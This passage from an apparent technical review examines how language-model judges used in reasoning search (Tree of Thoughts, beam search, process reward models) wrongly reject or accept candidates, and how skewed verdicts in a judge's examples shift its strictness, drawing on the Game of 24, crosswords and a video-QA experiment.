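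Most of the low-scoring StrategyQA solutions still had the right answer, so a strict threshold in the search would have discarded many correct answers. Some of those rejections would have been justified, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck. One question asks whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, and the expected answer is yes. One solution reached "yes" by saying that it "seems" Freya must share attributes with both, and the judge gave this vague step a low score. Another solution answered "no" because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, and it got high scores for sounding logical.

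A clearer case of a sound solution with low scores comes from GSM8K. Two people use 1/4 and 1/2 of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and the problem asks how many yards they use in total. One program adds the fractions, multiplies the sum by 364 and gets the correct answer, 273. But it stores the sum of the fractions, 0.75, under the name "total_yards", and Xie and colleagues attribute the low scores to this name. There is some reason to mark the program down, since 0.75 is not a number of yards, but a search that relied on the score could have dropped a program with the right answer.

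It is unclear whether the demonstrations contributed to such low scores, because Xie and colleagues did not vary the share of negative verdicts among them. Their appendix shows one demonstration for each task. One of six lines is incorrect in the GSM8K program, compared with one of four steps in the StrategyQA example and two of three in the example for CommonsenseQA, another set of commonsense questions. Comparing results across these tasks wouldn't isolate the effect of the share of negative verdicts, since the questions and answer formats also differ.

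### Trained scorers take over the search

Much of the later work on this kind of search uses process reward models instead of prompted judges. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared a process reward model with a score based only on the probability the model assigned to its own text. They ran beam searches with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Keeping four chains and ranking them with the process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over no search. Ranking them by text probability left one model's accuracy level and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Xie and colleagues had found some benefit from using this probability alone on GSM8K, with different models and a different search.

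Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by noise in the scores. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. If Δ is the true gap in quality between a correct candidate and the wrong ones, and *σ* is the typical size of the scoring error, they estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

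This estimate is cautious because it assumes that only one candidate is correct. When the gap is 2.33 times the typical error, the limit is about 16 candidates. Dalal and colleagues did not test prompted judges, but we can use the formula to estimate how a skewed prompt might affect one. If the prompt halved all the scores, both the gap and the errors would halve, so the limit would stay at about 16. If it halved the gap but not the errors, the limit would fall to about 3. A wide search would then be likely to pick wrong chains, even if the judge still scored sound steps higher on average.

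Current experiments also use a trained scorer to guide the search. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model ranks up to 48 candidate chains, and the search keeps the top four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that combines a chain's probability with an estimate of its correctness, as the method of Xie and colleagues does, but the estimate comes from a trained model.

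Recent methods still use verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect". *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models to give one for every step, and in one version to add an explanation. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about a solution and then labels the solution's steps, but its training rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses token probabilities in a new way, building a training signal from them so that a step scorer can learn without labels known to be correct.

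Models without special training in scoring steps are still used as judges, but their quality matters more in a search than ordinary tests suggest. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on tasks that included step-by-step beam search. The small models did about as well as the large ones on RewardBench, a common test of judges, but fell behind when their judgments had to guide or improve another model's answers.

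## Tree of Thoughts: how low labels remove partial solutions

In the beam search of Xie and colleagues, the judge's score was a probability, and a random draw gave even badly scored chains a chance to survive. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead had the judge rate partial chains with one of three words, and its search kept the best-rated chains and pruned the rest. In these experiments, from May 2023, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the steps.

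### The Game of 24

The main test was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Every solution takes three equations, so the search has three levels. At each level it works like this:

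1. The model sees the numbers that are left and proposes several possible next equations.
2. For each proposal, the judge sees the numbers that would then be left. It tries out a few calculations and answers "sure", "likely" or "impossible", depending on whether the numbers can still make 24. (The paper sometimes calls the middle label "maybe".)
3. The program asks for this rating three times and converts the labels into a single value.
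4. The program keeps the five partial chains with the highest values and drops the rest.

The judge is predicting whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, since the rules allow any correct equation as a step. A single calculation, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, is enough to justify "sure", but "impossible" is correct only if every possible calculation fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, count up to 24 possible equations when three numbers are left and 8 when two are left, which gives up to 192 ways to continue, though many are equivalent. Sometimes a rough check is enough, because numbers like 1, 2 and 3 are plainly too small. In less obvious cases, a judge that gives up after a handful of calculations may reject a partial solution that could still reach 24.

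On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4.0% with a single written-out chain and 74% with the search. About 60% of the single chains had already gone wrong at the first equation, so selecting early could help a lot. Writing 100 separate chains per puzzle helped less than the search. At least one chain was right for 49% of the puzzles, and the chains took more generated text (6,700 tokens per puzzle against 5,500).

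When the search kept one chain per level instead of five, it solved 45% of the puzzles. The gap suggests that the judge often ranked a dead end, a partial chain that can no longer make 24, above a solvable chain. A perfect judge would rank a solvable chain first whenever there was one, so keeping four more would add little.

### The labels in the judge's prompt

The judge's prompt contains demonstrations, so label skew could matter here. Two later studies that reuse the method print their prompts in full. The prompt from Chen and colleagues has three demonstrations, one for each label (they use "confident" instead of "sure"). The prompt from *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking a model's reasoning while the model writes it, has ten, of which five are labelled "sure", two "likely" and three "impossible".

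The ten demonstrations come in that order, so "sure" is the most common label but the last three are all "impossible". If GPT-3's biases carried over, the majority label would pull ratings up and the most recent labels would pull them down. Neither study varied the labels, so there is no evidence that either prompt makes its judge too harsh or too lenient.

The content of the demonstrations may matter too. Both prompts label 5, 7 and 8 as "likely", although no calculation with these numbers gives 24. Bhat and colleagues also label 5, 6 and 6 as "likely" after two failed attempts (5 + 6 + 6 = 17 and (6 − 5) × 6 = 6), missing the solution 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. A judge that copied this pattern would label both solvable chains and dead ends "likely".

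### From labels to values

Yao and colleagues say they convert the labels into numbers heuristically, but their paper doesn't give the numbers. Suppose the program counts 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible", and adds up the three ratings. A solvable chain that gets "likely", "likely" and "impossible" has a value of 2.001. If a harsher judge answers "impossible" all three times, the value falls to 0.003, the same as for an obvious dead end.

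Three ratings with three possible labels can combine in only ten ways, so only ten values are possible. The numbers assigned to the labels are so far apart that the ranking depends first on the number of "sure" ratings and then, when those are tied, on the number of "likely" ratings. Any other widely spaced numbers would give the same ranking.

Assigning numbers that are closer together to the labels can change which chain scores higher. Bhat and colleagues' prompt assigns 9 to "sure", 7 to "likely" and 1 to "impossible". If a program added up three such ratings, a chain with one "sure" and two "impossible" would get 11, while a chain with three "likely" would get 21. Yet the "sure" may be based on a calculation that does make 24, in which case the two "impossible" ratings are wrong.

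### Ties at the bottom

The example script that Princeton NLP, the research group behind the method, published with its code uses "greedy" selection, which keeps the highest values without a random draw. A uniform drop in fine-grained scores would not affect such a search, but a uniform drop in coarse labels can. Suppose a harsher prompt lowers every label by one step, so that "sure" becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes "impossible":

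| Chain | Solvable? | Original labels | Value | Lowered labels | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | sure, sure, likely | 41 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 |
| B | yes | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | impossible (three times) | 0.003 |
| C | no | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | impossible (three times) | 0.003 |
| D | no | impossible (three times) | 0.003 | impossible (three times) | 0.003 |

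"Impossible" is the lowest label, so B, C and D end up with the same value. Before the shift, a search that keeps two chains would have kept A and B. After the shift, it keeps A and one of the other three, and a random choice among them would keep B only one time in three.

A tie is more likely to eliminate a solvable chain when there are more candidates. The examples in Chen and colleagues' prompt for generating steps list eight next equations for a set of four numbers and seven for a set of three. At that rate, the first level has eight candidates for five places, so a chain that ties with all the others has a 63% chance of being kept. The second level has about 35 candidates for five places. If two rank higher than a solvable chain and the other 32 are dead ends that tie with it, the chain's chance of being kept is 3 in 33, or 9%.

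Asking the judge three times protects against occasional mistakes. If it calls a solvable chain "impossible" with a probability of 0.3 each time, independently, all three ratings are "impossible" only 2.7% of the time. At a probability of 0.6 this rises to 22%, and at 0.8 to 51%. A shift toward harshness therefore does little harm until it is large. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

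A shift toward high labels can also remove good chains. A dead end that wrongly gets one "sure" rating outranks a solvable chain with three "likely" ratings and takes one of the five places.

If the program drops chains by their label instead of their rank, a harsh judge does harm even when the search has room for every chain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the search could save computation by keeping fewer chains when some are labeled "impossible". That rule would remove chain B in the table after the shift, even if the search had room for it. Comparing candidates directly avoids this problem. In a creative writing task, Yao and colleagues showed the judge five plans at once and had it vote for the best. Because a vote always has a winner, a generally harsh judge can't reject every plan.

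### Losses over several levels

A solvable chain has to survive every level of the search. If its chance of surviving is *s* at each of *L* levels, independently, its chance of reaching the end is

$$P = s^L$$

With three levels, this is 0.73 for *s* = 0.9 and 0.34 for *s* = 0.7. A judge that seems only somewhat worse at a single level can therefore halve the success rate of the whole search.

These figures apply when only one chain at each level is solvable. If there are two, and each survives with a probability of 0.7, the chance that at least one survives is 0.91 per level and 0.75 over three levels. A harsh judge is therefore less harmful on problems with many solutions than on problems with one. These estimates are still somewhat optimistic, because a badly chosen prompt may well lower the ratings of both chains at once.

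### Crosswords and the word "agend"

Yao and colleagues used a search with a fixed threshold to solve small crosswords, each with a five-by-five grid and ten clues. The search fills in one word at a time, starting with the most promising. After each word, the judge checks whether some word could still fit each open clue, given the letters already in place. If the judge labels even one clue "impossible", the search abandons that board and everything that could follow from it, goes back one word and tries another.

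This rule gives the judge many chances to wrongly reject a board. Suppose eight clues are open, a word exists for each, and the judge wrongly answers "impossible" for 5% of such clues. If the errors are independent, the board has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of surviving. If a harsher prompt raised the error rate to 10%, that chance would fall to 43%.

GPT-4 sometimes answered "impossible" for words on a board that was already completely right. It also took the valid word "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Yao and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were, but they suspect that rare and obsolete words caused them. Balanced demonstrations and repeated ratings would not fix a gap in the judge's vocabulary.

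To find out whether the pruning did more harm than good, they also ran the search without it:

| Search | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| With pruning | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| With pruning, best board chosen using the answers | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |

Pruning helped overall. The search was limited to 100 steps, and without pruning it presumably used many of them on hopeless boards. But the search without pruning found the full solution to four games, although it submitted only one of them because its rule was to submit the board with the most words filled in. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four games within 100 steps. The judge's rejections therefore saved time on most puzzles, but in a few they probably removed boards that led to the solution.

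### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Chen and colleagues tested the judge separately from the generator, the model that proposes steps in the search. In some runs they replaced the judge with a program that knows the answers and picks a promising step with a set probability, from 20% to 100%. In others they replaced the generator in the same way. The language models they used were open models from 2024 with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were the Game of 24 and puzzles in which the solver works out from three people's statements who is telling the truth and who is lying.

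On the Game of 24, a more accurate simulated judge raised the success rate for every generator, and the strongest generator gained the most. On the truth-teller puzzles, the search beat a single chain of reasoning only when the simulated judge was very accurate. These puzzles have just two options per person, so the search has less to explore.

The results below are from the Game of 24, with real models in both roles. The search can produce up to five answers per puzzle, and the percentages are the average share that were right.

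| Generator | Single chain | Search, 2B judge | Search, 8B judge | Search, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator matters more than the judge, and they recommend pairing a large generator with a small judge to save money. Yao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, and to 31% when it replaced GPT-4 as the generator.

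The conclusion holds only if the judge is good enough, though. With the smallest judge, the 70-billion-parameter generator gained almost nothing from the search, and switching to the 8-billion-parameter judge tripled its success rate. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter judges led to nearly equal success, but they could still have made different errors, with one rejecting more good chains and the other accepting more dead ends.

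These results qualify an earlier claim by Ziru Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, that tree search beats simple re-ranking of answers only if the judge is at least 90% accurate, a level most models did not reach. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that this claim was based on a single generator, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many good chains a judge removes. In the first two levels of the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter of the steps the generators proposed could still lead to 24. If 20 of 100 proposals are solvable, a judge that always answers "impossible" is 80% accurate. A judge that rejects 10 of the 20 solvable proposals and makes no other mistake is 90% accurate, even though it removes half of the good chains.

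### Right answers that GPT-4 rejected

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured false rejections separately. They had GPT-4 check finished solutions to four kinds of problem and compared its verdicts with those of reliable checking programs. Graph colouring asks for a way to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms disguised.

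| Problem | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

On two of the four problems, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, right or wrong. Its accuracy on graph colouring was still 72.4%, because 382 of the 500 solutions were wrong. A judge that rejected every solution would have reached 76.4%.

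Some of the rejections in graph colouring came from GPT-4 objecting to connections that did not exist, which it did often. A colouring is valid only if every connection passes, so one imagined conflict is enough for a rejection, just as one clue labelled "impossible" is enough to abandon a crossword board. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

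Stechly and colleagues then let GPT-4 propose a solution, check it, and try again after each rejection, up to 15 times. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16% of problems with a single attempt but only 2% with this loop, because it rejected correct answers and often ended on worse ones. When a reliable program checked the answers instead and told GPT-4 only whether each was right, GPT-4 solved 38%. On Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected far fewer good plans, its own checking raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, and the program's checking raised it to 60%.

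These rates may not apply to a search over partial chains. Checking a finished colouring is mechanical, whereas a judge in a search has to forecast whether a solution is still possible, which may be harder. Stechly and colleagues also did not vary the demonstrations, so their results are not evidence that label skew caused the rejections.

### Newer models

The 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 2024 Llama models are far behind current models, and the Game of 24 is no longer a hard test. In experiments by Bhat and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, solved 95.0% of a different set of these puzzles just by writing out its reasoning. With Tree of Thoughts it also solved 95.0%, but used more than nine times as many tokens. On maze problems, Tree of Thoughts raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.3% but used more than seven times as many tokens.

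The search reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ZebraLogic puzzles from 95.5% to 17.2%. In these logic puzzles, the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives in each one and what they own. The search kept two chains per level for up to eight levels. If a correct partial solution had an 80% chance of surviving each level, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving all eight (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), which would be enough to explain the result. But Bhat and colleagues don't analyse the failures, and poor proposals or the limit of eight levels could equally be the cause.

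They report that the judge gave nearly every chain the same score when the task was to write programs or specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This persisted after several attempts to make the prompt produce more varied scores. If almost all candidates tie, the scores hardly guide the search, whether they are high or low.

Bhat and colleagues address this problem by replacing the judge with programs where possible. Their system checks the reasoning against explicit rules as the model writes and interrupts only when it finds a violation. On the Game of 24, this raised accuracy to 97.2% and used 62% as many tokens as plain reasoning.

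A search can also rank steps without asking a judge. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) use the probability that the model gave to each chain when writing it. They divide the chain's number of steps by this probability and extend the chain with the lowest result first. With a fixed budget of model calls, this method matched or beat Tree of Thoughts searches guided by a judge on three kinds of problem and with four models. A chain with a low probability stays in the queue, so the search can return to it if more probable chains don't lead to a solution.

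## An experiment that changed only the judge's examples

Ahmad and colleagues varied the verdicts in the judge's demonstrations, which none of the search experiments above did, but in an easier setting. Their judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, graded finished answers to questions about videos. It compared the text of each answer with a reference answer, without seeing the videos or any reasoning, and replied "Yes" to accept the answer or "No" to reject it.

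### Four sets of examples

A second model watched the videos and wrote the answers. The questions came from NExT-QA, which has clips of about 44 seconds and reference answers that are often whole phrases, and MSVD-QA, which has clips of under 10 seconds and mostly one-word answers. The judge's instructions described direct and indirect matches with the reference, which both counted as "Yes", and a third case in which the answer was about something else.

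The judge's prompt had four demonstrations, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. Of the four sets of demonstrations used, one had one "Yes" and three "No" verdicts, two had two of each, and one had three "Yes" and one "No".

For the main comparison, Ahmad and colleagues took 200 questions from each collection and kept the answers identical under every prompt, so only the judge's examples could change the verdicts. Two people marked the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided the rest.

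### More acceptances but no extra rejections

| Questions | Verdicts in the examples | Judge accepts | Humans accept | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
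| MSVD-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With the mostly-yes set, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the humans' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. The judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that the humans had rejected.

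The mostly-no set did not cause a matching drop in the judge's acceptance rate, which stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate on both collections. On NExT-QA, the judge made fewer false rejections with this set (30) than with either balanced set (42 and 36). A true drop of a few points could go undetected in a sample of 200, but a drop as large as the rise could not.

Overall agreement with the humans would not have revealed the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with them on 63.5% of answers when the label in most examples was "Yes", and on 59% and 65.5% with the two balanced sets of examples. The mostly "Yes" examples led the judge to make more false acceptances but fewer false rejections, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

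Ahmad and colleagues also found a correlation between the share of "Yes" examples and the acceptance rate of 0.76 on NExT-QA and 0.79 on MSVD-QA. Without the mostly-yes set, the correlations were −0.99 and −0.06. The acceptance rate therefore jumped with the mostly-yes set rather than rising gradually with the share of "Yes" examples.

### A shift in the margin

The judge outputs "Yes" when its logit for "Yes" is higher than its logit for "No". The difference between the two is the *margin*. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that skewed examples add a constant to every margin, as majority-label bias would. They also assume that the judge is already biased towards "Yes". Mostly-yes examples would then add to that bias and change many borderline answers to "Yes", while mostly-no examples would first have to cancel it.

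Here are five invented margins, with a shift of 1.5 in each direction:

| Answer | Balanced examples | Mostly yes (+1.5) | Mostly no (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (yes) | 4.5 (yes) | 1.5 (yes) |
| B | 2.0 (yes) | 3.5 (yes) | 0.5 (yes) |
| C | −0.5 (no) | 1.0 (yes) | −2.0 (no) |
| D | −1.0 (no) | 0.5 (yes) | −2.5 (no) |
| E | −3.0 (no) | −1.5 (no) | −4.5 (no) |

The upward shift raises the number of acceptances from two to four, and the downward shift leaves it at two. These equal shifts have a one-sided effect only because the borderline answers, C and D, both have margins below zero. If A and B had margins of 1.0 and 0.5, the downward shift would have made all five verdicts "No".

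The judge's scores can also change while its acceptance rate stays the same. After the downward shift, the judge still accepts B, but its probability of "Yes" for B has fallen from 0.88 to 0.62, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 would drop B. If this account is right, examples with mostly "No" answers could lower the scores in a search that uses the probability itself, like that of Xie and colleagues, even though such examples didn't change the verdicts in this experiment.

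### Does the account fit the results?

Ahmad and colleagues did not record the margins and present the account as an interpretation, but the counts allow a rough test of it. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted about 110 of the 200 answers with balanced examples and 172 with mostly-yes examples. If an equal shift toward "no" changed almost nothing, then about two-thirds of the roughly 90 answers the judge had rejected must have been just below the threshold, and almost none of the 110 it had accepted were just above it.

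That distribution would be odd. If the margins followed a bell curve, a downward shift as large as the upward one would have cut acceptance to about 21% on NExT-QA and 40% on MSVD-QA, but the actual rates were 58% and 64%. The account could still hold if the judge accepted answers by wide margins and rejected them by narrow ones. This could happen if answers that match the reference are easier to recognize than loosely related ones.

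A lean towards "Yes" doesn't produce the asymmetry by itself, because a judge that already accepts most answers has more acceptances to lose than to gain. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of answers and its margins follow a bell curve. Shifting the margins up by one standard deviation raises acceptance to 94%, and shifting them down by the same amount lowers it to 32%. The lean alone would therefore give the mostly-no set the larger effect.

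It is also doubtful that this judge had such a bias. With balanced examples, it accepted fewer answers than humans did in three of four cases (by 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points) and more in one (by 2.5). With no examples, it accepted 77.7% of answers in the full MSVD-QA test set, well above the 63.5% that humans accepted in the sample. But on NExT-QA, where the jump was larger, it accepted only 55.1%, slightly below the human figure of 56.5%.

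The human acceptance rate is uncertain, though, because the two annotators disagreed on 30 NExT-QA answers and the model used to break the ties agreed with the more lenient one. If all those ties had gone the other way, the rate could have been up to 15 points lower, and the judge would have looked lenient even with balanced examples.

Other studies disagree about which way Llama-3.1-8B leans. *Judging the Judges* (2024) treats a judge as giving the right verdict on some answers and guessing on the rest, and estimates that this model says "correct" in 82% of its guesses. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that the model leaned toward "No" on questions about English legal texts. It picked the second of two named options, such as "valid" and "void", 14% of the time, but said "No" 41% of the time when the same question was "Is this clause valid?" All five models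 in the study shifted toward "No" in this way, and four of them also said "No" more often when asked whether they disagreed. Part of the shift may come from a preference for the first option, since the two-option question always listed the equivalent of "Yes" first.

A simpler explanation is that the mostly-no examples hardly moved the margins. Recorded margins would show which explanation is right. If the margins fell under the mostly-no set while the verdicts stayed the same, the examples did have an effect, but it was too small to push the margins across the threshold.

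### Was it the share of "Yes" verdicts?

Only one set of examples had mostly "Yes" verdicts and only one had mostly "No", so the effect of any other peculiarity of either set could be mistaken for an effect of the skew in verdicts. One known difference is that the mostly-yes set had one question about causes and two about the order of events, while the others had two about causes and one about order. Every set also had one question asking for a description.

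Ahmad and colleagues consider this an unlikely cause, because average acceptance in NExT-QA differed by only about 9 points between the three types of question. But that difference is between the questions being judged, so it doesn't show how the judge responds when the questions in its examples change. Holding the answers fixed rules out an effect on the model that writes them, but not on the judge.

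The order of the verdicts is another possible cause. Each set kept the same order throughout, but different sets may have ended in different verdicts. If this judge has the same recency bias as GPT-3, a mostly-no set that ended in "Yes" might not lower the scores.

The examples may also have changed the judge's standard for "Yes", which covered both exact and indirect matches. Three examples that label loosely related answers "Yes" might make the judge more lenient even if the frequency of "Yes" had no effect. Testing several different sets of examples at each level of skew would help separate these explanations.

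The range of skew was also narrow. A prompt in which all the examples, or nine out of ten, have "No" verdicts might still make the judge harsher. Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim to the ratios they tested and note that the result may not apply to judges that give numerical scores.

The judge was one small model, and judges differ a lot in the kind of mistake they make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. All ten were highly accurate overall. On the 124 answers where at least 90%, but not all, of the judge set-ups agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were all false acceptances, while GPT-5.5's were all false rejections.

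### One example and the luck of the draw

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the judge on the full test sets with a single example in the prompt. They drew five examples for this and classified four of them by verdict. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge accepted:

| Example in the prompt | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 77.7 |
| "Yes", first example | 58.4 | 78.7 |
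| "Yes", second example | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| "No", first example | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| "No", second example | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| Not classified | 71.2 | 73.1 |

The judge accepted more answers after a "Yes" example than after a "No" example, by an average of 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 points on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues take this as support for their main result. One advantage of this evidence is that the second "Yes" example came from a set with the usual mix of question types, and the judge still accepted more answers with it than with either "No" example on both collections.

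But on MSVD-QA the asymmetry is reversed. Compared with a prompt without examples, the "Yes" examples raised acceptance by less than 1 point on average, while the "No" examples lowered it by 6.8 points. This is the study's only evidence that negative examples might make a judge harsher, and it is weak. Nearly all of the drop comes from one example, and the model that generated the answers also received that example, so the answers may have changed along with the verdicts.

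Using four examples also lowered acceptance on MSVD-QA, from 77.7% to between 66.4% and 68.5%, for every set except the mostly-yes one. The balanced sets lowered it about as much as the mostly-no set, so an imbalance between yes and no examples can't be the main reason. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that examples with long answers led the first model to write longer answers, which matched the one-word references less well.

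The choice of example affected acceptance more than the example's verdict did. On NExT-QA, acceptance ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across the five examples, and the two with a "No" verdict differed by almost 6 points. A researcher who happened to test only the best example would have reported a gain of 16.1 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.126).

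This makes small experiments on skew hard to trust. The standard deviation between draws was 6.8 points. If that is typical, a true difference of 5 points would reach two standard errors only with about 15 "Yes" and 15 "No" examples, each tested separately. Results varied much less with four examples in the prompt. Apart from the mostly-yes set, all were within 4.2 points of each other on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA.

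### Judges that accept too readily

Ahmad and colleagues see a similar one-sided pattern in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models judged feedback written by language models on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

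As in the Game of 24, accuracy is misleading here. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than a judge with these rates, which is right about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. Out of 100 comments, it would on average reject 4 invalid ones and 15 valid ones. If a search used such a judge on candidates that were mostly sound, about four out of five of the candidates it pruned would be sound.

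Jain and colleagues did better by counting feedback as invalid whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, against 19.2% for a simple majority, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They also used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. With labels for five models' feedback, they could estimate, to within 1.2 percentage points, how much of a sixth model's feedback was valid. This corrects only the overall rate, so it would not help choose which candidates to keep in a search.

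After mostly-yes examples, the Llama judge looked much like the judges Jain and colleagues tested. On NExT-QA, it accepted 94% of the answers that humans accepted and rejected 24% of those that humans rejected. Jain and colleagues' prompt contained one worked example, labeled "valid". Their results show that judges can be too lenient, but they tested no other prompts, so they could not tell whether the label caused the leniency.

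### From video answers to reasoning steps

No published study seems to have varied the share of negative verdicts among the examples given to a judge of reasoning steps. *PRMBench* (2025) comes fairly close, but it varied the number of examples and not their verdicts. It tested GPT-4o and two Gemini models as step judges with zero, one and two examples, and their scores changed by at most 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. That score combines performance on sound and unsound steps, so a judge could become harsher without its score changing much. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) changed how strict a step judge is by altering the model's internal activity, and left the examples alone.

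The claim that negative examples make a judge reject sound candidates is untested for reasoning steps. The main experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, which tested finished answers and used examples with three "No" verdicts for every "Yes", did not support it.

Ahmad and colleagues' result may not carry over to judging steps, because a judge's bias depends on the task. *FreePRM* (2025) reports that the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, when asked to find the first wrong step in maths solutions, accepted between 0.8% and 6.2% of the fully correct ones, depending on the set of problems. If examples have the most effect when they reinforce an existing bias, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, negative examples would do more harm than positive ones to a step judge like this, although it already accepts so few correct solutions that they could barely reduce the number further. *Benchmarking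 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, can still be strongly biased towards "yes" or "no", and that the direction depends on the model.

Classification experiments also suggest that a downward shift is possible. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses, and varied the share that were malignant. The models' predictions of malignancy rose and fell nearly in proportion to that share. GPT-4o and Gemini behaved similarly with chest X-rays, except when every example was positive. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which tested four models on detecting defamatory offences in text, most of the models found more of the real cases when the examples were balanced than when they matched the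 class proportions in the data. Real cases were presumably a minority in the data, which would mean that fewer positive examples led to fewer positive verdicts.

Longer prompts can also make judges stricter. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false acceptances when the prompts were shortest and had no examples. The share fell to 52.4% with the longest prompts, which had detailed instructions and several examples. Accuracy hardly changed. At the average of 96.5%, a judge made about 21 errors on the 600 answers, so its false rejections rose from about 4 to about 10. The instructions and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which made the judges stricter.

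A judge can be stricter without being better at telling good work from bad. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that models checking planned actions rejected more plans, both good and bad, when they had to review more actions at once.

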